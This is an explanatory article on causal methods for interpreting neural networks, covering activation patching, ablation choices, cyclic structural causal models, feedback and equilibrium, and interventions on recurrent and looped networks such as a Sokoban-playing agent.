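# Choosing causal methods for interpreting the inside of neural networks

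## What a causal claim about a network's parts involves

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so the people who build a network don't know in advance what any given part of the calculation does. To find out, researchers usually overwrite an intermediate value while the network runs and see how the output changes. They then make a causal claim, that the part they changed causes, or helps to cause, some behaviour. These experiments are easy to run, but a researcher has to settle a good deal before such a claim means anything definite.

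### Inside a forward pass

Most of these experiments now use transformers, the architecture of nearly all recent language models. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. The software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running sum at each token position. Every layer takes this sum as input and adds to it. After the last layer, the network converts the sum at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

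A transformer layer normally makes two kinds of addition to the stream. *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. As Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, a head computes three vectors for each token (a query, a key and a value), compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel. The *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately and adds the result back. GPT-2 small, an old model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

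Causal theory has a standard format for systems of this kind. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, give the formal version. Every variable Vₙ obeys an equation

Vₙ = fₙ(PA(Vₙ), Uₙ)

where PA(Vₙ) stands for its "parents", the variables that feed into it directly, and Uₙ is a noise term from outside the model. The variables also have an order, and parents always come earlier in it. The model is therefore acyclic, and once the noise terms have values there is exactly one solution for everything else. (Models with loops can have several, which makes them a harder case.) An *intervention* replaces an equation and leaves the others as they were. The new equation can be as crude as "V₃ = 0". *Abstract Counterfactuals for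 Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the same definition, and allows for replacing several equations at once.

A forward pass fits this format. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write it as two equations. The first, a⁽⁰⁾ = x, sets the activations at layer zero to the input, and the second, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), makes each layer's activations a function of the previous layer's. Neither equation has a noise term. Randomness enters afterwards, when the software samples the next token according to the logits. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to write this step as an equation too, by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. If those random numbers are fixed, the entire generated text is deterministic.

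Interpretability researchers have an advantage over most scientists because every causal arrow, equation and coefficient in the network is recorded in a file. An epidemiologist, for example, has to argue about whether a causal arrow exists at all.

### All the causes and no explanation

Yet the file explains very little. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write a language model down in full as a giant composite function, but that the result would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They also give the usual philosophical test for a cause: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. For single units in a network, this test is too permissive to be useful. A small change to almost any neuron will shift the logits a little, so nearly everything in the network is a cause of nearly every output.

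A causal claim about a network's parts requires a choice of parts. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat the full computation as the complete causal graph, which they note is too large to serve as the explanation. Researchers therefore have to pick out the nodes that matter or merge nodes into bigger ones. The candidates include single neurons, attention heads, whole layers, and *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred neurons, and the number of possible directions is unlimited. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers often do not state explicitly which kind of unit they mean.

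A unit also needs a description, because people want to know what it does (for example, "head 9.6 copies a name from earlier in the sentence") and not only that it affects the output. The same activations may fit several descriptions, and the weights don't show which is right. One family of tests, causal abstraction, compares the network with a simpler algorithm and checks whether matching interventions on the two have matching results. Geiger illustrates this in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* with a transformer that adds two-digit numbers and an algorithm that carries the one.

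### Swapping a name

One example is enough to show the main interventions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The paper mainly measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

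Suppose a researcher suspects that head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) contributes to this. The oldest test is *ablation*, which overwrites the head's output with an uninformative value to see what goes wrong. Wang and colleagues tried zero, the obvious value, and got noisy results. They suggested that zero might mislead because it is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual average output as a kind of constant. They switched to *mean ablation*, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences.

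The choice of reference sentences matters because an average keeps whatever they have in common and removes whatever varies among them. If the researchers had averaged over their original sentences, the mean would still have carried the information that one of the names occurs twice, which the task depends on. So they averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This average still shows that the head outputs a name, but not which one. "Removing a head" therefore means removing certain information relative to a comparison that somebody had to choose.

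*Activation patching* makes the comparison explicit. In place of an average, the researcher inserts the value that the same component took in a run on a different input. Let the clean prompt be the sentence above, and let the corrupted prompt be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". Patching can go in either direction:

- *Noising*: run the clean prompt, but give head 9.6 the output it had on the corrupted prompt. If the preference for "Mary" drops, the clean behaviour depended on that head's normal output.
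- *Denoising*: run the corrupted prompt, but give head 9.6 the output it had on the clean prompt. If the preference for "Mary" comes back, the head's clean output was enough to restore it.

Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is +3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. Noising the head lowers the clean difference to +2.0, an effect of 1.5. Denoising it raises the corrupted difference to −2.6, an effect of 0.9. The two effects differ even though the head, the pair of prompts and the head's pair of values are the same, because the rest of the network is processing a different sentence in each case.

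Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the asymmetry with two toy circuits. In the first, a component C responds only if A *and* B both carry the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, since B is still corrupted. In the second, C responds if A *or* B carries the signal. Denoising finds both inputs, but noising one has no effect because the other still carries the signal. A researcher who uses only one direction will therefore miss parts of one of these circuits, with no sign that anything is missing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising and denoising measure two different causal quantities, and that the gap between them is an interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect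 that depends on the state of the rest of the network.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. A patch can only reveal components that handle some *difference* between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a sentence of this type, and what each brings out. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, their list looks like this:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
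|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | the answer and its place in the sentence | components that handle the value or the position of the answer |
| John and Mary … Mary | the answer, but not its place | components that handle the value only |
| Mary and John … Alice | no name occurs twice | components specific to the task, such as those that detect the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | every name, and the repetition | all the relevant components |

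A head that tracks only the answer's position in the sentence would show up under the top row but not under the second, even though the head itself hadn't changed. For the same reason, a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts the researcher used, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against extending it to others.

### Three rungs of evidence

Causal theorists sort questions into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with the example of a chatbot refusing a harmful request.

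The lowest level is association. A researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations at some layer predict refusal. Formally, this tests whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y is the behaviour and h the activations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations. If it succeeds, the researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that anything later in the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

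On the middle rung, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. The "do" marks a value set by intervention rather than one that occurred on its own. If refusals go up, the intervention changes refusal *under the conditions tested*, which is a causal finding. But other parts of the network might have the same effect, so the result does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism. It also does not show that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a refusal). Joshi and colleagues say the same about the name task. Patching head 9.6 may show that changing this head changes the answer on the prompts in the experiment, but not that head 9.6 is the mechanism.

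The top rung concerns a single case. For example, if a jailbreak worked on one prompt and the model complied, we can ask which change to the activations *would have* made it refuse on that occasion. The standard method is to infer the outside factors at work from what happened, make the change, and then compute forward with those factors held fixed. The answer holds only for that forward pass.

Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching carries out only the middle step of that recipe because it lacks a structural model. This seems too strict for raw activations on a fixed prompt. The network's own equations are a structural model, the forward pass has no hidden noise to infer, and rerunning it with one activation changed gives exactly the logits that would have resulted. The objection does apply to sampled text and to concepts. As Ravfogel and colleagues stress, two models can give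 the same result for every possible intervention and still give different counterfactuals. What a sampled sentence would have been therefore depends on an assumption about how the random draw works, and their Gumbel version is one option among several. Concepts are a bigger problem because the weights don't specify which activations represent them. Someone must establish which activations represent "harmful" before testing whether the model would have refused if the request had registered as harmful.

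In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung implied by the claim's wording. Between 47% and 54% of the claims used language from a higher rung than the method could support, depending on how one treats conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The figure deserves some caution because language models classified the claims, with human checks on 43 of them, and seven models that repeated the exercise agreed only moderately. The scoring also treated hedged claims as if they were unhedged. The result therefore reflects what a quick reader might take away from these papers, and by that measure overclaiming is common.

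### The four choices

A question on the right rung can still be vague. Statisticians use the word *estimand* for the exact quantity that would answer a question if it could be computed perfectly. "What does head 9.6 do?" has no estimand. "By how much does the average logit difference fall, over these sentences, if head 9.6 gets its output from the swapped sentence?" has one. An estimand is *identifiable* if the available evidence and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Probing alone may not meet this condition. Suppose a probe predicts refusal from the activations at some layer, and the estimand is that layer's effect on the refusal rate. The effect could be large, or it could be zero because an earlier layer encodes something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. The probe's accuracy is consistent with both possibilities, and higher accuracy would be too. Joshi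 and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

A researcher who chooses a method therefore chooses a unit to intervene on, an intervention, an estimand, and a causal graph to assume when interpreting the result, whether or not they think of these four choices separately.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the unit was an attention head at a particular token position, and the resulting circuit (a set of components that together carry out the task) had 26 heads. Using neurons or directions as units would have required different experiments and might have led to a different explanation. The intervention for their knockouts was mean ablation over the three-name sentences. Mueller and colleagues express the general pattern as an *indirect effect*, the output measure when the unit has its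 natural value minus the same measure when the researcher sets the unit to an alternative value. The formula doesn't specify the alternative, which could be zero, an average or the unit's value on another prompt, and each choice gives a different number.

For the estimand, Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, but they also reported the probability of the right name, which averaged 49%. A head that raised the scores of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount would make "Mary" more probable without changing the logit difference, so it would count as part of the mechanism only if the estimand were the probability. Another decision is whether to count all of a component's influence or only some of it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) separates the total effect of A on B, found by forcing A to a new value, from the direct effect, found by changing only what A passes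 to B along the edge between them.

The assumed graph is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the true low-level graph is known. Researchers reason with a coarser graph, though, and they decide what goes in it. Wang and colleagues made attention heads the nodes and never intervened on MLP layers in their main experiments. When they measured the "direct" effect of a head on the output, they counted every route that avoided other heads, including routes through MLP layers. If the MLP layers are also nodes, part of that direct effect becomes indirect. The choice matters because the model could not do the task at all once they knocked out every MLP layer after the first. Heimersheim and Nanda give a related case with two components, A and B. A may influence the output only through B, or A may influence it directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching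 of whole components gives the same results for both. To tell them apart, a researcher has to patch the individual path from A to the output, and will only think of doing so if the assumed graph allows both possibilities.

### If experiments are cheap

In late 2022 the interpretability team at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a summary of discussions among researchers at several organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research. The team wrote that causal analysis is the gold standard in most sciences but is often hard to carry out, whereas in artificial networks it is easy because an experiment only requires running a program. They concluded that the field can and should hold itself to much higher standards of evidence than sciences such as biology. They gave no data for this argument, and they warned that the post might not represent the views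 of everyone who took part in the discussions.

Intervening on a neural network is faster and easier to repeat than intervening on an animal. A biologist may wait months to switch off one gene in one animal, and can never test that animal twice in the same state. Someone with a copy of GPT-2 small can switch off each of its 144 attention heads in turn on the same sentence, restore the model exactly, and repeat the test with a different replacement value.

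Although each experiment takes little compute, there are far too many possible experiments to run them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of them, before counting neurons, directions, replacement values or prompts. Researchers can run only a tiny fraction of these, so they need a way to choose which ones. Running more experiments also doesn't fix a badly chosen estimand. Ten thousand noising experiments give a very precise estimate of the noising effect, but that precision is wasted if answering the question requires denoising. Mueller and colleagues' advice to choose methods that suit the research objective is sound but incomplete, because the right method also depends on the network. In the toy circuits with AND and OR, the objective is the same, but the right experiment differs because the parts are connected differently.

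Although intervening on a network is easy, the choice of method still matters, and it depends partly on how the network is built. The most basic structural fact to check is whether the graph contains a loop, because the guarantee of a single solution depends on there being none.

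## Causal theory with and without feedback

The variables in an acyclic model can always be listed with causes before effects and computed in that order. Each step gives one value, so the model has exactly one solution. This remains true after an intervention, because an intervention only deletes arrows into the variable it sets, and deleting arrows can't create a loop. A researcher can therefore overwrite any number of activations in a forward pass, and the network will still produce exactly one set of logits.

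If X depends on Y and Y depends on X, neither comes first, so their equations must be solved together. Simultaneous equations can have one solution, several or none. An intervention changes the equations, so it can change the number of solutions.

### Interventions with no answer, or two

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, worked out which parts of causal theory still hold when loops are allowed. Their main condition is *unique solvability*. A model is uniquely solvable if exactly one set of values satisfies all its equations for almost every value of the noise terms, meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. A group of variables within a model is uniquely solvable if its own equations give exactly one value for each member, whatever values the variables outside the group take. In an acyclic model, every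 group is uniquely solvable.

A cyclic model can pass as a whole and fail for some of its parts, which becomes a problem as soon as somebody intervenes. One of their counterexamples has two variables and no noise:

X₁ = X₁ + X₁² − X₂ + 1

X₂ = 1 if X₁ is zero, and X₂ + 1 otherwise

The first equation simplifies to X₂ = X₁² + 1. The second can only hold if X₁ is zero, since no number equals itself plus one, so the only solution is X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1. If we hold X₁ at 2, the second equation becomes X₂ = X₂ + 1, and the model has no solution. If we instead hold X₂ at 5, the second equation disappears and the first requires X₁² = 4, which both 2 and −2 satisfy. The model therefore has no single answer to the causal question "What would X₁ be if X₂ were 5?"

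Few real systems would have such contrived equations. Bongers and colleagues prove that if every group of variables in a model is uniquely solvable, every group remains uniquely solvable after any intervention that holds variables at fixed values. Acyclic models meet this condition, and so do many models with loops.

### A loop worked through

Here is a loop that behaves well:

X = 0.5Y + e

Y = 0.8X + f

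The terms e and f are outside inputs. Both start at zero, so X and Y are zero too.

Suppose we hold X at 1. This replaces the first equation and cuts the loop, because Y no longer influences X. Y moves to 0.8 and stays there.

Now suppose we leave both equations in place and permanently raise e by 1. X rises, which raises Y, which raises X again. Substituting the second equation into the first gives X = 0.4X + 1, so X = 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 and Y = 0.8X ≈ 1.33. The 0.4 is the product of the two coefficients, which is the fraction of a change in X that returns to X after one pass around the loop.

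We can get the same answer by unrolling the loop, giving each variable a separate copy for each round and computing the rounds in turn. The first round sets X to 1 and Y to 0.8. In the second, X is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 = 1.4. X then rises to 1.56, 1.624 and so on, with each increase 0.4 times the last, so it approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, which is about 1.67. The unrolled version has no loops, because the second X depends on the first Y and not on itself. Both versions give the same limit, but only the unrolled one also gives the values in each round before it.

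| Intervention | X settles at | Y settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Hold X at 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Raise e by 1 for good | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Raise e by 1 for one round only | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, X falls from 1 to 0.4 to 0.16 as it returns to zero, so "increase X by one" could mean at least three different experiments. Most of this ambiguity disappears in a single forward pass. Adding 1 to an activation whose value is 3 has the same effect as setting it to 4, because nothing later in the pass feeds back to change it.

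*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) treats holding and pushing as cases of one operation, which multiplies a variable's equation by a number a and adds a number b. Holding is the case where a is zero. The paper also gives a simple sufficient test for the safe class. If one round of updating brings any two states of the model closer together by at least some fixed proportion, then every group of variables is uniquely solvable. The example passes because one update shrinks the larger of the two gaps, in X or in Y, to at most 0.8 of its size. The paper's guarantee covers multiplying by numbers between −1 and 1, but a larger multiplier can leave the model without a unique solution. Multiplying Y's equation by 2.5 does this, because it turns the coefficient of 0.8 into 2 and brings the product round the loop to 1.

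When the product is 1, each pass around the loop returns the full value of X. The equation becomes X = X + 1, which has no solution, and the unrolled values grow without limit (1, 2, 3 and so on). Above 1, the equation has a solution again, but the unrolled values don't approach it. With a product of 1.5, the formula gives X = 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2, while the unrolled values are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and rising. Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues (2015), whose *BACKSHIFT* method learns linear models with loops, accept that such solutions exist but consider them of little practical interest.

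An intervention can push a model over this edge without touching any coefficient. Bongers and colleagues give a linear example:

X₁ = X₂ + e₁

X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + e₂

X₃ = −X₁ + e₃

X₁ and X₂ affect each other, and the product of the two effects is exactly 1, so this loop would have no solution on its own. The full model has a solution because X₃ subtracts whatever X₁ adds. If X₃ is held at 1, the subtraction stops and X₁ must equal itself plus 1 + e₁ + e₂. That requires 1 + e₁ + e₂ to be zero, which has probability zero for continuous noise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues make a similar point about stability. When loops overlap, one may damp another, so a system that settles when left alone can diverge once an experimenter blocks the damping loop. They therefore require the product of the effects around *every* loop to be below 1 in absolute value, and not only that the whole system settles.

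### Perfect adaptation

Feedback can also hide a cause's effect completely. Suppose a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees while it is 10 degrees outside. The room loses 100 watts for each degree of difference, so the heater runs at 1,000 watts. Somebody opens a window, which doubles the loss to 200 watts per degree. The room cools, and the controller keeps turning up the heater until it runs at 2,000 watts and the room is back at 20 degrees. Anyone who compared only the temperature before the window was opened with the temperature an hour later would wrongly conclude that opening it had no effect on the temperature.

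The controller in this example is an *integral controller*, so called because it adds up the error over time:

dH/dt = k(20 − T)

H is the heater's power, T is the temperature and k is a positive constant. The power stops changing only when T is exactly 20, so if the temperature settles, it settles at 20. (An ordinary on-off thermostat is a rougher version of this controller.) A real cause has a temporary effect but no lasting one, because the feedback loop cancels it. This is called *perfect adaptation*.

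Clamping the heater at 1,000 watts reveals the window's effect. With the window open, the room settles at 15 degrees, because 1,000 watts now maintains only a five-degree difference between indoors and outdoors. The window's effect on the settled temperature is therefore −5 degrees with the heater clamped and 0 with it free. Both numbers are correct, but only the second includes the controller's response, and a researcher who doesn't know about the controller won't know which one they have measured. The temperature in the first few minutes and the heater's power, which doubled, would have revealed that response.

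Adaptation is often only partial. If the controller responded just to the current error, adding 300 watts for each degree below 20, the room would settle at 18. An experimenter would see a drop of two degrees and could easily take it for the window's whole effect. (Compensation doesn't always need a loop, as the backup heads in transformers show.)

### Equilibrium and the order of causes

Economists and physicists often describe a system only by the equations that hold once it has settled. These equations don't show which variables cause which. In 1953, Herbert Simon proposed a way to work this out, called *causal ordering*. The method is to solve the smallest set of equations that can be solved without the others, substitute the results into the rest, and repeat. Variables solved earlier are causes of the later ones that depend on them.

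Iwasaki and Simon later applied this to a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, an example that Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, take up again. If we set the physical constants to 1, the settled tub obeys three equations:

- outflow = inflow
- outflow = drain size × pressure
- pressure = depth

The inflow and the drain size come from outside. The first equation then has one unknown, so it gives the outflow. The second gives the pressure, and the third gives the depth. The causal order is inflow, outflow, pressure, depth, with the drain size entering at the pressure. With an inflow of 6 and a drain of size 2, the outflow is 6 and the pressure and depth are both 3. Widening the drain to 3 lowers the pressure and depth to 2 but leaves the outflow at 6. This is perfect adaptation again, without a controller.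 The wider drain lets out more water until the falling level cancels the gain. Blom and colleagues prove that causal ordering correctly predicts which variables a change like this can affect, provided that the equations have unique solutions before and after. It also gives less obvious predictions, such as that moving the tub to the moon would change only the depth.

But the order looks backwards, because pressure pushes water out of a bath and the graph puts outflow before pressure. This matters if somebody intervenes on the depth. Suppose they hold it at 4 with the original drain. Depth comes last in the causal order, so the graph implies that the outflow stays at 6. In a real tub, topped up as needed to keep the depth at 4, the pressure would be 4 and the outflow 8.

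The first answer comes from letting the system settle, drawing the graph, and then intervening on the graph. The second comes from intervening on the system and then letting it settle. Denver Dash showed in 2005 that the result can depend on which of these two operations comes first. In the bathtub, the depth normally rises or falls until the outflow equals the inflow. Holding the depth fixed switches that mechanism off, so the equation "outflow = inflow" no longer applies, even though in the causal order it determined the outflow and seemed to have nothing to do with depth. With the depth held at 4, widening the drain from 2 to 3 raises the outflow from 8 to 12, an effect that was hidden when the depth could adjust.

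One remedy is to record which variable each equation governs. Mooij (2013), in *Causal Inference in case of feedback*, a lecture on turning differential equations into causal models, uses this pair:

dX/dt = −0.5X + Y

dY/dt = −X + 0.2Y

At rest, the first equation gives X = 2Y and the second gives Y = 5X. Mooij labels the first equation X and the second Y, so anyone who holds X fixed knows to delete the first and keep the second. If X is held at 1, the labelled model gives Y = 5.

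The labels don't guarantee that the system ever reaches the predicted state. Left alone, this system spirals in to zero. But with X held at 1, the rate of change of Y is 0.2Y − 1, which is positive when Y is above 5 and negative when it is below, so Y moves away from 5 unless it starts exactly there. A system that settles on its own can therefore have an intervention for which the equilibrium equations give a single solution that would never be observed in practice.

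*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, July 2026) goes further, arguing that equilibrium erases the direction of causation rather than just hiding it. Its main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. Compressing the gas at constant temperature changes its pressure, while changing the pressure on a movable piston changes its volume, so the law itself has no causal direction. Kalinin objects that existing frameworks either require a direction in advance, or check whether such a law can still hold under an intervention without turning it into an equation for the variable that responds. He proposes storing these laws as "causal zeros", which are constraints with no direction. An intervention on one must name both the variable the experimenter sets and the variable to solve for, which turns the constraint into an ordinary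 directed equation. For feedback, he proposes going back to the differential equations. In a physical system where influence takes time to travel, a loop between variables at a single instant appears only because the model omits time, and restoring time turns the loop into a sequence of effects.

This is a single-author preprint about physical systems. Kalinin doesn't claim that cyclic models are illegitimate. Judea Pearl, who developed much of modern causal theory, had already argued that equilibrium laws need no new formalism because a more detailed set of directed equations underlies them. Kalinin replies that the differential equations are that more detailed set, which seems to concede much of Pearl's point. For neural networks, causal zeros look unnecessary, since the program already specifies which value it computes from which. His advice about time applies much better. In a network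 that feeds its output back in as input, software usually computes one step after another, so the unrolled graph is available and exact. The researcher still has to decide whether to intervene at one step or at all of them, and whether to measure the next step or the final state.

### Inferring the graph from independence

Many causal methods try to infer the graph from data alone, using *conditional independence*. Two variables are independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one tells us nothing more about the other. For example, in a chain A → B → C with some noise at each step, A and C are independent given B. The PC algorithm, the classic method of this kind, tests for independences and uses them to infer the graph. It removes the connection between any two variables that are independent given some set of the others, then works out the direction of the remaining connections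 where it can.

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of the field, sets out the two assumptions that methods like this usually need. The *Markov property* means that every independence implied by the graph appears in the data, and *faithfulness* means that the data contain no other independences. Even when both hold, more than one graph may fit the data. For example, if a linear chain A → B → C has Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, its data fit A ← B → C and A ← B ← C equally well, but changing A affects C only in the original chain.

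Feedback undermines faithfulness. In settled data from the heated room, window and temperature are independent, so the algorithm doesn't connect them. Blom and colleagues show that its output for the settled bathtub has no straightforward causal reading either. The independences follow the order from outflow to pressure to depth, and a researcher who took those arrows literally would make the mistake about holding the depth. Sometimes researchers can't even tell from the data that there is a loop. Bongers and colleagues describe a two-variable loop with Gaussian noise that has exactly the distribution of a model with no loop. More experiments can help, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues recover linear loops without knowing where the interventions took place, but they need data from at least three settings in which outside pushes differ in strength.

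These methods suit a forward pass no better, even though it has no loops. One reason is that the wiring is already in the network's file, so there is nothing for them to find. The other is that a network is deterministic. Let A vary with the input, and let B = 2A and C = B + 1. Given A, we know B exactly, so C adds no information about B. B and C are therefore independent given A, even though B is the direct cause of C. Each pair of these variables is independent given the third, so a version of the PC algorithm that runs all such tests before removing anything would delete every connection. The same thing happens throughout a network. A neuron's inputs determine its value, so given those inputs it is independent of everything else, including the neurons it feeds.

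The independences predicted by *d-separation*, the standard rule for reading independences off a graph, still hold in a deterministic acyclic network. But many other independences hold as well, so faithfulness fails and nobody can infer the graph from the independences. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about choosing between candidate circuits, describes this as determinism breaking d-separation. That is slightly too strong, but the post is right that no acyclic graph is faithful to data like these.

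If we measure only a few neurons, the rest of the network acts like noise, so the dependence is no longer exact. But the unmeasured neurons are also common causes of the measured ones, and the PC algorithm assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes. Interventions avoid both problems. Setting B to 7 makes C equal 8 whatever A is, which is enough to establish that B affects C.

### Other formalisms

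The post describes three alternatives to the usual graph-based models. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2024) start with a set of independent factors, like separate coin flips, and treat every variable as a function of them. Two variables are structurally independent if they have no factor in common. These models can handle determinism because every variable is already a deterministic function of the factors. *Causal spaces* (Park and colleagues) define causal effects on events, so a researcher doesn't have to divide the system into variables first. This is attractive for language models, where nobody knows in advance which units are meaningful. According to the post, causal spaces can also handle loops and continuous time. *Counterfactual spaces*, also from Park and colleagues, formalise comparisons between several possible worlds. According to the post, this makes them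 a better fit for patching, which compares two runs of a network.

The post doesn't apply any of the three alternatives to a network, though. Its experiment uses ordinary patching, in both directions, to compare small subcircuits of a toy model. One set of nodes scores highest, but subcircuits with those nodes and different connections get identical scores. The post doesn't show that any of the alternatives would distinguish between these subcircuits.

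Applying a factored space model to a language model would also require finding independent factors behind ordinary text, which is difficult because the words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. Even with suitable factors, most neurons in a densely connected network probably depend on most of the input, so nearly every pair would share a factor and the formalism would find very little structural independence. Causal spaces remove the need to choose variables at the start, but a researcher still has to choose which events to intervene on and which effects to report. A convincing demonstration would use one of these formalisms to correctly predict the effect of an intervention on a trained network where the standard model had failed to do so.

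## Experiments on networks that reuse their own output

Many neural networks feed their own output back in as input. Almost all of them, with the exception of equilibrium networks, compute a value at one step and read it at a later one. This delay lets a researcher unroll the network into an acyclic graph with one copy of each component per step, as with the loop between X and Y.

| Kind of network | What returns as input | Does unrolling give an acyclic graph? | Is equilibrium theory needed? |
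|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | a hidden state, updated at each time step | yes | only to ask where the state settles |
| Language model writing text | each token it picks | yes, with the random draws as outside inputs | no |
| Latent-reasoning model | a vector, in place of a token | yes | no |
| Looped transformer | the residual stream, which passes through the same layers again | yes, for a set number of passes | only to ask what happens in the limit |
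| Equilibrium network | a layer's own output, at the same instant | no, only the solver's steps unroll | yes |

After unrolling a network, a researcher must make two choices that don't arise in a single forward pass through ordinary layers. The first is how many copies of a component to change. If there are a hundred, "ablate the component" could mean changing one or all of them. The second is whether to hold the later steps at their values from the original run or let the network recompute them. Holding them fixed shows only the effect that reaches the output without going through those steps, while recomputing them shows the total effect.

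### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, used trial and error to train a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters to play the game. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move, and its hidden state carries over to the next move.

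Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected the hidden state's 96 channels, each of which is a grid with one number per square of the board. They labelled 59 of them "path channels", in which a high number on a square generally means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. To test whether these channels store a plan, they erased each channel's memory by setting its previous value to zero, then let the network recompute the channel from its current input and the other channels. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, which makes the comparison fairer, still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

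That experiment blocks memory from one move to the next. It doesn't show that a particular number in a channel causes a particular move, so the same paper also edited the channels to try to make the network choose a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the channels that track boxes and 53.2% for those that track the player. (The player channels only matter when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.)

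An edit at one step may not last. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, edited the plan in the same type of network using a probe for the direction in which each box would move. The box went in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time on average, and in 82.5% of cases the researchers could get it to go in at least one of the three alternative directions. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better plan and followed it. The network may have corrected the edit, like the heater that brings a room back to 20 degrees. The researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that they edited only the square where the box was and the rest of the state still contained the old plan. Editing the whole route at once would help to distinguish between these explanations.

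This network is also in a second loop, because its moves change the board it sees next. The 2024 study cut this outer loop by showing the network the same board several times without carrying out its moves, while the hidden state kept updating. Six of these "thinking steps" at the start of a level raised the solve rate by 4.7%. They also removed about 75% of the early cases of the player walking in a circle without touching a box. This suggests that walking in circles mostly gives the network more time to compute, which would have been hard to establish with both loops running.

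### Transformers that repeat their layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) unroll this loop by counting each execution of a layer as a "virtual layer", so two layers repeated eight times make sixteen virtual layers.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small looped transformers on a task where every intermediate step has a known answer. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order, and the model must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. In a model that runs a block of four layers eight times, probes could read off successive intermediate nodes, at roughly one hop per pass through the block.

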